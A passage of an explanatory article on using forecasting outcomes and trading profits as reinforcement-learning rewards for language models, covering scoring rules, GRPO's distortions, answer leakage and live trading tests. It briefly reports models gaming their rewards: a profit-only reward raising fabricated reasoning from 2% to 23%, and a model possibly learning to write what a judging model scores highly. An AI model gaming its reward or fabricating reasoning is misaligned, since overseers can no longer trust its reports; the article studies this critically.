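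An agent does best under this rule by reporting what it believes. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The agent can't affect $q(1-q)$, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is zero only when $p = q$. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, three possible reports compare as follows:

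| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $y$, then for an event with a 70% chance of happening, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. An agent would therefore learn to report 1 for any event more likely than not.

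The table also shows how noisy the reward is on a single question. The event happens seven times out of ten, and whenever it does, the overconfident forecast of 0.9 scores better than the honest 0.7. On average, the honest forecast scores only 0.04 better, and it takes about 80 independent questions of this kind for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A forecasting agent therefore needs many questions, even though each answer is exact.

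### Training on past questions

Past questions are the quickest source of reward because their answers are already known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model related to the larger DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 questions from Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price approximates the event's probability. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and put news headlines from before that date into the prompt. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability, but did not search for information itself. The researchers presented the questions in date order and used each one only once, because repeated passes taught the model the answers. In a larger run, they added 100,000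 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

They tested the results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, using the Brier score and expected calibration error, both of which are better when lower. Expected calibration error groups similar forecasts into bins and is the average gap between the forecasts in each bin and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
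|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model's score and the market's. Some of that improvement comes from combining seven forecasts per question and from the generated questions. With the original 10,000 questions and the same algorithm, the score was 0.199. Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every test question, at the market price plus one cent for costs, and the trained model made $52 on $433 of purchases. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market was close to 50%. The model's forecasts seem to have contained information that the price didn't reflect, although they were worse than the market's overall.

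Their choice of algorithm mattered because standard GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, can undo the Brier score's incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7, and two rollouts forecast 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecast scores better by 0.08. If it doesn't, the 0.7 forecast scores better by 0.32. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in both cases the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1. The 0.9 forecast then has an average advantage of $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Larger groups have the same problem when their forecasts are close together.

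The model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but that model sometimes produced Chinese or gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for both. Their best model used ReMax, a related algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing.

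Jeen, Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic applied the same idea to a much larger model in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10,000 generated questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?". Mantic's research agents gathered information on each question before training began, and the model saw the same stored summary in every attempt. It made eight attempts per question. The team used the Brier score as the reward and did not divide by the standard deviation.

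Jeen and colleagues also tried the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses as its reward. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it has no lower bound. An agent that gives 0.1% to something that then happens loses 6.9 points under the log score and just under 1 under the Brier score, so one unexpected outcome can dominate a training update. Jeen and colleagues found training with the Brier score more stable, and suggest that this is because its range is fixed.

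They tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and used the platform's version of the log score, $100(1 + \log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true outcome. Always guessing 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the models without this training. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. A version trained without the research summaries and Mantic's forecasting tools gained only 3 points.

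A developer can reward a model for matching the market's current price instead of the eventual outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) does this with 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. A price of 0.7 is a far steadier target than a yes or a no, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the event to resolve. But the reward then depends on other people's opinion of the event, so a model that matches the price perfectly also copies the market's mistakes.

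### How answers leak into past questions

A question about a past event is a fair test only if the model has no access to the answer. The answer may be in its weights if the event happened before the end of its training data. It may also turn up in a search limited to earlier dates, because web pages change after publication and search engines sometimes get dates wrong. For example, an article dated 3 March but updated on 10 March can reveal what happened on 8 March.

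The choice of questions can also leak information. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June, and some of them ask whether a minister will resign by December. Only the questions where the minister did resign have resolved by then, so the answer is always yes. Questions about related events can also reveal each other's answers. A model trained on the answer to "Will the party win the election in May?" can probably predict who will be prime minister in June.

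Turtel and colleagues took precautions against most of this in their test set. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved, and they kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they built the dataset. They also used OpenAI's o3 to look for headlines containing information from the future, and dropped the questions it flagged. They describe these as extra steps for the test set, so some leaks may remain in the training questions. Those may do more lasting harm than leaks in the test set, which inflate the score, because the model can learn to rely on hints it won't have in real use.

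The Mantic experiment is weaker here because its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The model had not seen the test questions, but it had trained on outcomes from the same months and later, some of which could have revealed the answers. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since remembered outcomes should help most when the model has no research to read, and the version without research improved less. But that version also lacked the forecasting tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of research.

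Live questions prevent all of these leaks because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the agent answers, but they are slow. *OpenForecaster*, which describes training on questions about past news, rejects truly future events because the developer would wait weeks for any useful signal.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, reduced the wait to one day by asking only about things that should be settled by the following evening. They trained three small open models this way: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each day goes as follows:

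1. Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F.
2. A language model removes questions that public evidence couldn't settle, that don't matter, or that are unsafe to publish. About 2,047 remain on an average day.
3. The software balances the subjects, groups similar questions together and keeps one from each group, for a total of 500.
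4. At 20:00, the agent starts on the questions, with four rollouts for each. It has to run at least one live Google search before it gives a probability. The software stores every query, search result and forecast.
5. At 20:30 the next evening, the software looks up the outcomes and fills in the missing rewards. Each rollout gets $-B$, or −1 if it contains no valid probability.
6. GRPO compares the four rollouts of each question and updates the weights. The update skips the text of the search results, since the agent didn't write it.

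Filling in rewards later makes the data slightly stale. If the agent starts a new batch at 20:00 and the update on the previous batch starts after 20:30, each batch trains a model at least one update newer than the one that produced it. This lag should matter little with eight small updates. If rewards took a month to arrive, the model would have changed about thirty times since it made the forecast.

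After eight days, Han and colleagues tested the saved versions of each model on the same day's new questions. Accuracy, with a forecast of 50% or more counted as a yes, generally rose with each day of training, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. They chart these gains but don't state their size in the text. The final versions did better than the originals in most subject areas. In a separate four-day experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, more questions per day generally led to better results.

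The test covered only one day. If it started with 500 questions and lost the usual third for lack of an answer, about 320 were left. Judging by the margin of error in Turtel and colleagues' test, a Brier score from 320 questions is uncertain by about 0.025 either way, which is as large as the improvement they found. Comparing versions on the same questions removes much of this noise, so the upward trend in three models is still decent evidence that something improved. But results also vary from day to day. When Han and colleagues ran several leading models on a harder set of questions for four days in a row, all of them did much worse on the third day.

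The calibration result is a little surprising, because FutureWorld appears to use the standard form of GRPO that made Turtel and colleagues' model overconfident. Eight days may be too short for overconfidence to develop, or the untrained models may have been so badly calibrated that almost any feedback helped.

### The questions with no answer in time

FutureWorld discards questions that have no retrievable answer on the scheduled evening, which averaged 35.65% of questions over five days of observation. Some events had happened but the website hadn't published the result, and others had been postponed or cancelled. At that rate, 500 questions a day for eight days leave about 2,570 for training.

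Discarding them wastes computation, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and it can also bias what the agent learns, for example by changing the mix of subjects. Official statistics often come out late, so the agent gets less practice forecasting them than the balanced set of 500 was meant to provide.

A more serious bias appears if yes answers arrive faster than no answers. This is plausible for many events, since a website reports a resignation within minutes but may never report that nobody resigned. In an invented example, 30% of events happen, and the software finds the answer in time for 90% of those that happen and 55% of those that don't. It then misses 34.5% of all answers, close to the real figure, and the event happened in 41% of the remaining questions. An agent trained on those questions learns to predict 41% when the true rate is 30%. A test that discards questions in the same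 way would miss the error, because 41% would appear well calibrated.

Nobody has reported how large this effect is in FutureWorld. Waiting one more evening reduced the unanswered share to 20%, so it would be fairly easy to check by comparing the answers that arrived late with those that arrived on time. A developer could also keep unanswered questions pending and train on them once the answers arrive, though the data would be staler.

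### What the agents may have learned

The agents search the live web, which includes prediction markets and betting odds. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such sites may give an agent an advantage. In Turtel and colleagues' test, an agent that copied the Polymarket price would have scored 0.151, far better than any model they trained. If a FutureWorld agent learned to look up the odds, it would score better on questions that have a market, but no better on a company's internal questions, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time.

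The gains also have simpler possible explanations. The reward of −1 for an invalid answer teaches a small model to use the right format, and avoiding invalid answers in the test can raise its score. The model may also learn how often the answer is no. Most questions about a one-degree temperature range resolve to no, and a model that shifts its forecasts towards no will improve on accuracy, Brier score and calibration without getting better at judging which events are more likely. In the previous Metaculus tournament, 18.8% of questions resolved to yes, and forecasting that probability for every question in the test scored 22.3 points, nearly half the trained model's score.

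A control group would separate these possibilities. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier paper by Turtel, Franklin and Philipp Schoenegger, included a model trained on randomised outcomes. If that model improves as much as the one trained on real outcomes, the improvement can't have come from learning what happened. FutureWorld has no such control. It also lacks a group trained on the same number of past questions, which would directly test whether live outcomes are better than replayed ones.

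I see no strong reason to expect live outcomes to give a better training signal than past ones, since a forecast of 0.7 earns the same reward whether the answer arrives tomorrow or has been known for a year. The advantages of training on live questions are that the answers can't leak and the agent can practise searching the real web. Han and colleagues rightly point out that the models in the two earlier studies never learned to search, because they read material gathered in advance.

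*Do Your Own Research* (2026) has since used past questions to train an agent to search. The training setup filters out information from after the forecast date, hides the tools that show market prices, and uses only questions with market probabilities between 10% and 90%. All the questions postdate the underlying model's release, and every test question resolves after the training questions. If the filter works, this method gets most of the benefits of FutureWorld without waiting for questions to resolve, but even one leaked article in a rollout could teach the agent to look for leaks.

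| Study | Outcomes | Where the information comes from | Training questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Replayed | Headlines chosen in advance | 10,000, then 110,000 | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Jeen and colleagues | Replayed | Stored research summaries | About 10,000 | Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8 |
| Han and colleagues | Live | The agent's own web searches | 500 a day for eight days, about a third discarded | Gains on all three measures, shown in charts |

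The results in the last column come from different questions and scoring rules, so they don't show which method works best.

### Outcomes that are years away

A next-day question mostly tests whether the agent can find the latest figure and knows how much it tends to move overnight. Slow trends matter more over several years, but they have little effect on next-day rewards. For example, suppose a price moves at random each day with a standard deviation of $1 and also drifts upwards by 5 cents a day. The chance that it rises tomorrow is 52%. An agent that ignores the drift and says 50% loses 0.0004 in expected Brier score, which is too little to make a noticeable difference in training. Over five years, or 1,825 days, the drift adds up to about $91, while the random moves have a standard deviation of only about $43. The chance of a rise is then 98%, and an agent that still says 50% loses 0.23.

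Past questions don't solve this, because a model already knows the world up to the end of its training data. The longest clean forecast a developer can check is about as long as the time since then, or one year for a model whose data ends a year ago. *Do Your Own Research* sets its forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the outcome. A developer could store forecasts about 2036 and wait, but by then nobody would still be training the model that made them. The answers would also all come from a single decade, so one war or recession could determine hundreds of them.

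Some of what a model learns from short forecasts may still carry over. *OpenForecaster* reports that training on forecasts improved calibration on benchmarks of science, mathematics and factual questions, which suggests that a model can learn to match its confidence to its knowledge more generally. It also reports that long-range predictions became more consistent. An inconsistent model might, for example, give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2035. A developer can check for such contradictions without waiting for outcomes, but a model that gives 5% for both years passes the check even if the true figure is 60%.

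## Trading profits and losses as reward

Market prices can also supply a reward. An agent recommends buying a share, the price moves, and the developer calculates what the recommendation earned. A trading result has a size as well as a direction, unlike the answer to a yes-or-no forecast, so the developer must decide how much a large gain should count compared with a small one.

### From a price change to a reward

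Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained Qwen3-4B to read about a company, write an investment report and end it with one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy. An early version, which they call Trading-R0, calculated the reward from the price as follows:

1. Take the stock's return over a fixed period after the decision and subtract the market's return over the same period. The result is the excess return, $e$. A stock that rises 2% while the market rises 3% has an excess return of −1%.
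2. Turn the recommendation into a signal $s$, from −2 for strong sell to +2 for strong buy.
3. If $s$ and $e$ have the same sign, the agent got the direction right and earns

$$R = b\left(1 - \frac{\big|\,|s| - I(e)\,\big|}{2}\right)\min\left(1, \frac{|e|}{u}\right) - \kappa$$

4. If the signs differ, the agent pays a penalty that grows with the size of the move and is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma$ above 1 makes a wrong call cost more than a right one earns.
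5. If the agent says hold, it earns a reward when $e$ is close to zero and pays a penalty when it isn't.

Here $b$ is the largest possible reward, $u$ is the size of move at which the reward stops growing, and $\kappa$ is the cost of trading. $I(e)$ is the number of thresholds, out of two, that the move has passed, so the agent does best when the strength of its recommendation matches the size of the move. Suppose $b$ is 1, $u$ is 5%, $\kappa$ is 0.05 and the thresholds are 1% and 3%. If a stock then beats the market by 4%, "strong buy" earns $0.8 - 0.05 = 0.75$ and "buy" earns $0.4 - 0.05 = 0.35$.

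Trading-R0 failed, but this formula may not be the cause. Xiao and colleagues had added the market reward to rewards for the report's format, and the two conflicted. The model swung between tidy reports with little analysis and noisy guesses about prices.

Trading-R1 trains its finished model on format, use of evidence and decisions in separate stages, and replaces the formula with labels. It combines a stock's returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, each divided by its recent volatility, and ranks the results. The top 15% of days are labeled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell". A recommendation that matches the label scores 1, one with the right direction but the wrong strength scores 0.75, and the worst mistakes score -2 or lower.

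The published details contain two inconsistencies. The text describes returns after the decision, but the printed algorithm compares the current price with an earlier one, which gives the return before the decision. If the code matches the printed algorithm, training rewarded the model for describing a trend already shown in its prompt. The text also says that wrongly optimistic calls should receive larger penalties than wrongly pessimistic ones, because markets fall faster than they rise. But in the printed reward table, the penalty is 2.25 for a strong sell before a strong rise and only 2 for a strong buy before a strong fall.

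The labels also favour buying by design, since Xiao and colleagues chose large, growing companies that they expected to keep rising. With the printed rewards, an agent that ignores its input and always answers "buy" averages about −0.06 per decision, compared with −0.33 for one that always answers "hold". The model can therefore improve its reward a good deal just by learning to answer "buy" more often.

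All the outcomes in Trading-R1 come from prices between January 2024 and May 2025. The model was therefore trained on replayed outcomes, and its mistakes lost no real money.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Investors often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If the annual average is $\mu$ and the annual standard deviation is $\sigma$, the ratio is $S = \mu/\sigma$. After $T$ years, the standard error of the average annual return is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, assuming that returns are independent from one day to the next. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

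$$t \approx \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = S\sqrt{T}$$

By convention, researchers want a $t$ of about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, well above the US stock market's long-run ratio, needs four years to reach an expected $t$ of 2. Even then, it has only about a 50% chance of passing, because its measured $t$ is about as likely to fall below that average as above it.

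| Length of record | Expected t with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 | True Sharpe ratio needed for an expected t of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days, in a market that never closes | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| 50 trading days | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 year | 1 | 2 |
| 4 years | 2 | 1 |

Xiao and colleagues tested Trading-R1 on prices from June to August 2024. It made money on all five stocks and the one index fund reported, with returns between 2.4% and 8.1%. Its best Sharpe ratio was for Nvidia, reported as 2.72 in the results table but 1.88 in the text. Over three months, those ratios correspond to a $t$-statistic of 1.4 or 0.9, and the other five results are weaker. GPT-4.1, which had no special training in trading, also made money on all six, averaging 3.2% to Trading-R1's 5.0%. The results are compatible with Trading-R1 having some skill or none.

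Training data has the same problem, even when the dataset is large. Trading-R1's roughly 100,000 examples cover 14 stocks and funds over 354 trading days, which gives fewer than 5,000 distinct combinations of stock and day, each with about 20 versions of the day's information. The outcomes for neighbouring days also mostly overlap, because the labels are based on returns over up to 15 days, and 354 days contain only about 24 separate 15-day periods. The 14 stocks and funds are not independent either, since the share prices of big American companies tend to rise and fall together.

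### What a noisy profit does to the weights

One day's profit or loss is weak evidence of trading skill. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a daily ratio of $1/\sqrt{252}$, or 0.063, since a year has about 252 trading days. If returns follow a bell curve, the strategy makes money on about 52.5% of days, so on nearly half of all days an agent that trades this well gets a worse reward than one that does nothing.

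Running more rollouts doesn't average out this luck. If GRPO scores eight attempts at the same day's decision, it scores them all on the same price move. When a surprise takeover bid makes the stock jump, every rollout that chose to buy gets credit, whatever its reasons. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the part of the result that all the attempts share, such as a rise in the whole market when every rollout bought something, but the group still contains only one observation of how the stock did.

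GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removed the incentive for honest probabilities in Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiment, can also reward a losing trading strategy. Suppose that an agent can sell insurance that earns $1 on 95 days out of 100 and loses $30 on the other five. Selling loses 55 cents a day on average, so the agent should stay out. In a group where half the rollouts sell and half stay out, the sellers get an advantage of +1 on each good day and −1 on each bad day, because the division gives a $30 loss the same weight as a $1 gain. Their average advantage is $0.95 - 0.05 = +0.9$, so training pushes the model strongly towards selling.

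### Why maximising expected profit leads to ruin

An agent can also go broke while maximising exactly the average that it should. Suppose it can bet repeatedly at even money and wins 55% of the time. If it stakes a fraction $f$ of its wealth, its expected wealth after one bet is its current wealth multiplied by

$$0.55(1+f) + 0.45(1-f) = 1 + 0.1f$$

Expected profit is largest when $f = 1$, so an agent that maximises it stakes everything on every bet. Its chance of surviving ten bets is $0.55^{10}$, or about one in 400. The average profit is high because a tiny share of rollouts end with very large gains.

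The usual remedy is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the growth rate over a long series of bets:

$$g(f) = 0.55\ln(1+f) + 0.45\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.55/(1+f) = 0.45/(1-f)$, so $f = 0.1$. More generally, the best stake at even money is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of winning. This rule is known as the Kelly criterion. The table shows what happens to $1,000 after 100 bets:

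| Stake each time | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,705 | $1,650 |
| 20% | $7,245 | $986 |
| 50% | $131,501 | 14 cents |
| 100% | $13.8 million | $0 |

An agent that stakes 20% has the same edge as one that stakes 10%, but it typically ends up slightly poorer than it began. It would choose 20% if it mistook its 55% win rate for 60%. This is an easy mistake, since it takes about 400 bets to distinguish a 55% win rate from a coin toss at a $t$ of 2. Noise therefore affects how much an agent bets as well as what it bets on.

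A developer could use the logarithm of wealth as the reward, but standard GRPO would undo much of the benefit if each rollout contained a single bet. If one rollout stakes 10% of its wealth and another stakes 20% on the same bet, the larger stake gets an advantage of +1 when the bet wins, which happens 55% of the time, and −1 when it loses. Training would therefore keep favouring larger stakes. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation fixes this, as it did for forecasts. Longer rollouts also help, because over 100 bets the 20% stake ends up behind the 10% stake about seven times in ten.

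When a model loses all its money in a rollout, the training software starts the next one with a full account. A person who lost everything would have to stop trading, and fear of this may keep them from betting it all. The model's loss affects it only through the update to its weights, so the developer has to build any desired caution into the reward. Trading-R1 partly avoids this problem by restricting the model to five recommendations with fixed positions in the portfolio.

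### Checking the reasoning before crediting the profit

A profit is better evidence of skill if the agent had a good reason for the trade. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to build this idea into the reward. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads a daily news briefing and picks stocks from the whole Chinese market. Its market reward $r$ is the return on those stocks over the next ten days, minus the return on the CSI 300 index and 0.3% for trading costs.

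Checking the model's reasoning against a briefing of about 30,000 tokens is slow and unreliable, so the system first retrieves the passages that mention the chosen stocks. Another language model then scores whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the passages. The average of these three scores is $s$, which is between 0 and 1.

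Sun and colleagues combined $r$ and $s$ in two ways. The fixed version simply adds them, as $r + 2s$. The dynamic version multiplies the profit or loss by an amount that depends on the reasoning:

$$G(r, s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A 4% profit counts as 6% with perfect reasoning and 2% with none, and a 4% loss counts as −4% with perfect reasoning and −8% with none. Profits and losses need different multipliers because under $r \times s$, a loss with worthless reasoning goes unpenalized. When the team used that rule for both, the model's reasoning score was 0.71 on profitable picks but only 0.58 on losing ones. With the dynamic reward, it was 0.97 even on losing picks.

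They trained the model on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested it on both Chinese and US stocks from July to October 2025. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Model | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.90 | 16.9% | 2.18 |
| Market reward only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.44 | 12.6% | 1.71 |
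| Fixed version | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 11.4% | 1.47 |
| Dynamic version | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.97 | 15.3% | 1.95 |
| Stock index | 17.9% | 3.31 | n/a | 10.4% | 2.42 |

The clearest result is in the reasoning scores. When Sun and colleagues rewarded profit alone, the model's returns in China rose, but its reasoning deteriorated and its rate of fabrication rose from 2% to 23%. Rewarding the reasoning as well prevented this. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the reasoning score was also part of the training reward, and a model can learn to write whatever the judging model scores highly. Sun and colleagues leave open whether longer training would lead to this.

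The financial results are much weaker evidence. All the trained versions earned more than the untrained model in China, but less than it in the US. Sun and colleagues conclude that the dynamic version carries over best to a new market, which is true only in comparison with the other trained versions. In both countries, the index had a better Sharpe ratio than any of these models. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from four months of returns has a standard error of about 1.7, far larger than most of the differences in the table. Comparing models over the same months removes some of this noise, but repeating the training five times doesn't, because all five runs were tested on the same market data.

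The dynamic reward may also encourage risk. Once the model's reasoning score reaches 0.97, the reward multiplies profits by about 1.47 and losses by about 1.03, whatever the trade. A pick that is equally likely to gain or lose 10% then has an expected reward of about +2.2%, although its expected profit is zero. In the Chinese test, the dynamic version had the largest fall from a peak, at 12.0% compared with 9.8% before training. But the fixed version, which lacks this asymmetry, fell by almost as much, so the test doesn't show that the multiplier caused the larger fall.

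### A correct reward that wasn't enough

An agent can fail to learn to trade even when market luck is removed from its reward. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested this in a simulated game whose best strategy mathematicians had already worked out. A broker takes orders from a well-informed trader and ordinary clients, and must decide how fast to offset them in the open market. Trading quickly is expensive, but waiting leaves the broker holding shares whose price may fall.

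The learners were small neural networks trained with PPO, not LLMs. Their reward at each step was the change in the broker's wealth, with a penalty for unsold shares. Wong and Campajola removed the unpredictable part of each price move from this reward. That part averages zero, so removing it leaves the best strategy unchanged and makes the reward much less noisy than the profits and losses of any real trading account.

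The better of two network designs came fairly close to the known best strategy when there were no ordinary clients, but it failed when clients placed random orders. With those orders, the best strategy earned 0.13 on average in the game's units, while the better network lost 7.06 and the other lost 39.19. The reward formula and the network's size do not seem to have caused the failure. Wong and Campajola checked the formula to within rounding error, and the better network could copy the best strategy well when they showed it the right answers, though they ran this copying test without client orders.

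The most likely cause was credit assignment. In 120 situations, Wong and Campajola compared two moderately different trading speeds and checked whether PPO's reward-predicting network and full simulations rated the same one higher. They agreed in 51.7% of cases, barely better than chance. The network's predictions separated good situations from bad ones but didn't identify which action would improve a given situation. Each game has 5,000 decisions, and the random orders that follow a decision easily hide its effect.

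They also added hints to the reward, based on the exact value of every situation in the solved game. The average result improved by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14. Starting from the known strategy worked a little better. When they halved the cost of trading and let PPO adjust the old strategy, all five training runs improved, but they closed only 2.2% of the gap to the new best strategy.

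GRPO has no reward-predicting network, so an LLM trained with it can't fail in exactly this way, but GRPO still has to assign credit for a profit to the decisions that caused it. This is much easier for an LLM that makes one recommendation per rollout than for the broker. An LLM that manages a portfolio for a year would have a problem similar to the broker's, with a far noisier reward.

### Live trading tests

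Several groups have let LLMs trade at live prices, some with real money. These trials are tests rather than training, because the agents' weights stay the same. An agent may still change its behaviour after reading about its past losses in its prompt.

The start-up Nof1 ran the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, in autumn 2025. In its first season, six leading models each had $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days. Qwen3 Max finished first, and four of the six lost money. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected $t$-statistic of only 0.2 over 17 days, while the luckiest of six traders with no skill has an expected $t$ of about 1.3 if their results are independent. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which model trades best. Large losses do show how much risk a model took, which is easier to measure over a short period than skill.

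Yu, Li and You (2025) ran a longer and broader test in *LiveTradeBench*. For 50 trading days from August to October 2025, 21 models each managed a portfolio of 15 large US stocks and another of ten Polymarket contracts. The prices and news were live, but the trades were simulated. Every model made money on stocks, with GPT-4.1 first at 6.25%. These returns are limited evidence of trading skill, because the models could hold cash or buy shares but couldn't bet on a fall, and the results table includes no index for comparison.

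GPT-4.1 had the highest Sharpe ratio on stocks of the 21 models, at 2.64. Over 50 days, that corresponds to a $t$-statistic of about 1.2, while the best of 21 independent traders with no skill would be expected to reach about 1.9 by luck. On Polymarket, GPT-4.1 lost 34%, and 17 of the 21 models lost money. Of the 42 results across both markets, only Kimi K2's 53% loss on Polymarket has a $t$-statistic above 2 or below −2. Chance alone would produce about two such results if no model had any skill.

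These figures also undermine Yu and colleagues' conclusion that general ability doesn't carry over to trading. That conclusion rests on their finding of almost no correlation between a model's returns on stocks and its score on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. But if the returns are mostly noise, they would hardly correlate with anything, including real trading skill.

Yu and colleagues also tested directly whether the models were guessing, by calculating what each would have earned if its decisions had taken effect several days late. If the decisions contain timely information, a delay should reduce returns. Delays reduced returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay slightly improved returns on stocks. In the formula as printed, a longer delay also leaves fewer days in the market, which alone would reduce profits when prices are rising. The test therefore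 provides some evidence of timing skill on Polymarket and very little on stocks.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes more confidently, from another live test, that LLM agents can trade profitably in real time. Its most consistent agent returned 8.61% on Tesla shares, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.39, and 9.45% on shares in the drug company BioMarin, with a ratio of 1.96. These figures and the reported volatility imply that the test lasted two to three months, so the $t$ values are only about 0.6 and 0.9, which is too low to show that the agents would make a profit again.

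*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports no such success in a much larger deployment of 3,505 accounts, which users funded with real cryptocurrency. A Qwen3 model ran each account, trading 12 memecoins (tokens with little value beyond their popularity) for 21 days. A second group of agents traded cryptocurrency derivatives from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the second lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders.

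Having thousands of accounts mostly doesn't solve the problem of noise, because they ran the same model on the same few tokens in the same three weeks. If the results of any two accounts have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ accounts contain about as much information as $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 3,505 accounts are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A deployment of this size is more useful for studying behaviour, such as how often agents misread an instruction, than for measuring profit.

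### Why backtests flatter a model

A backtest scores a trading strategy on old prices. It usually overstates how good the strategy is, partly because developers try many ideas and report the best. If a developer tests 100 worthless strategies on one year of prices, the best will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. The same selection effect made the best of 100 refund agents look better than it was.

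An LLM may also remember events from the test period, as it may with past forecasting questions. Trading-R1 was tested on June to August 2024, but its underlying model, Qwen3-4B, came out in April 2025 and could have read about those months. Xiao and colleagues left them out of the trading data they trained on, but included the months before and after. A training example from early September 2024 includes up to 30 days of earlier news and 15 days of earlier prices, so it would reveal part of August unless they also left out the following weeks. Sun and colleagues were more careful and tested Trade-R1 only on months after its underlying model's knowledge cutoff.

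The choice of stocks can also leak information. Trading-R1's stocks include Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, which were among the world's most valuable companies by the end of the period. Someone choosing stocks in January 2024 couldn't have been sure which companies those would be. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their selection, which leans towards AI-related companies during a boom, biases the model towards buying.

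Trading costs are easy to leave out and can remove most of a profit. Trade-R1's reward deducts 0.3% for buying and selling a stock. The strategy may replace its whole portfolio every ten trading days, which would cost about 7.5% a year. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 LLM trading systems that had been tested in a backtest, in a simulation or live. Only 47 of the 80 reports stated their trading costs, 50 separated training from test data by date, and 48 dealt with survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist.

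A backtest also assumes that the agent's own orders don't move the price. Yu and colleagues make the same assumption in their live test, which is reasonable for a small holding of Nvidia but less so for a thinly traded Polymarket contract. Suppose a strategy earns 0.4% per trade with $10,000. If a fund uses it with $10 million, and the fund's orders push the price up by 0.3% when it buys and down by 0.3% when it sells, the strategy loses 0.2% per trade. Thousands of copies of one model can also move the price, even if each account is small, because they tend to buy at the same time.

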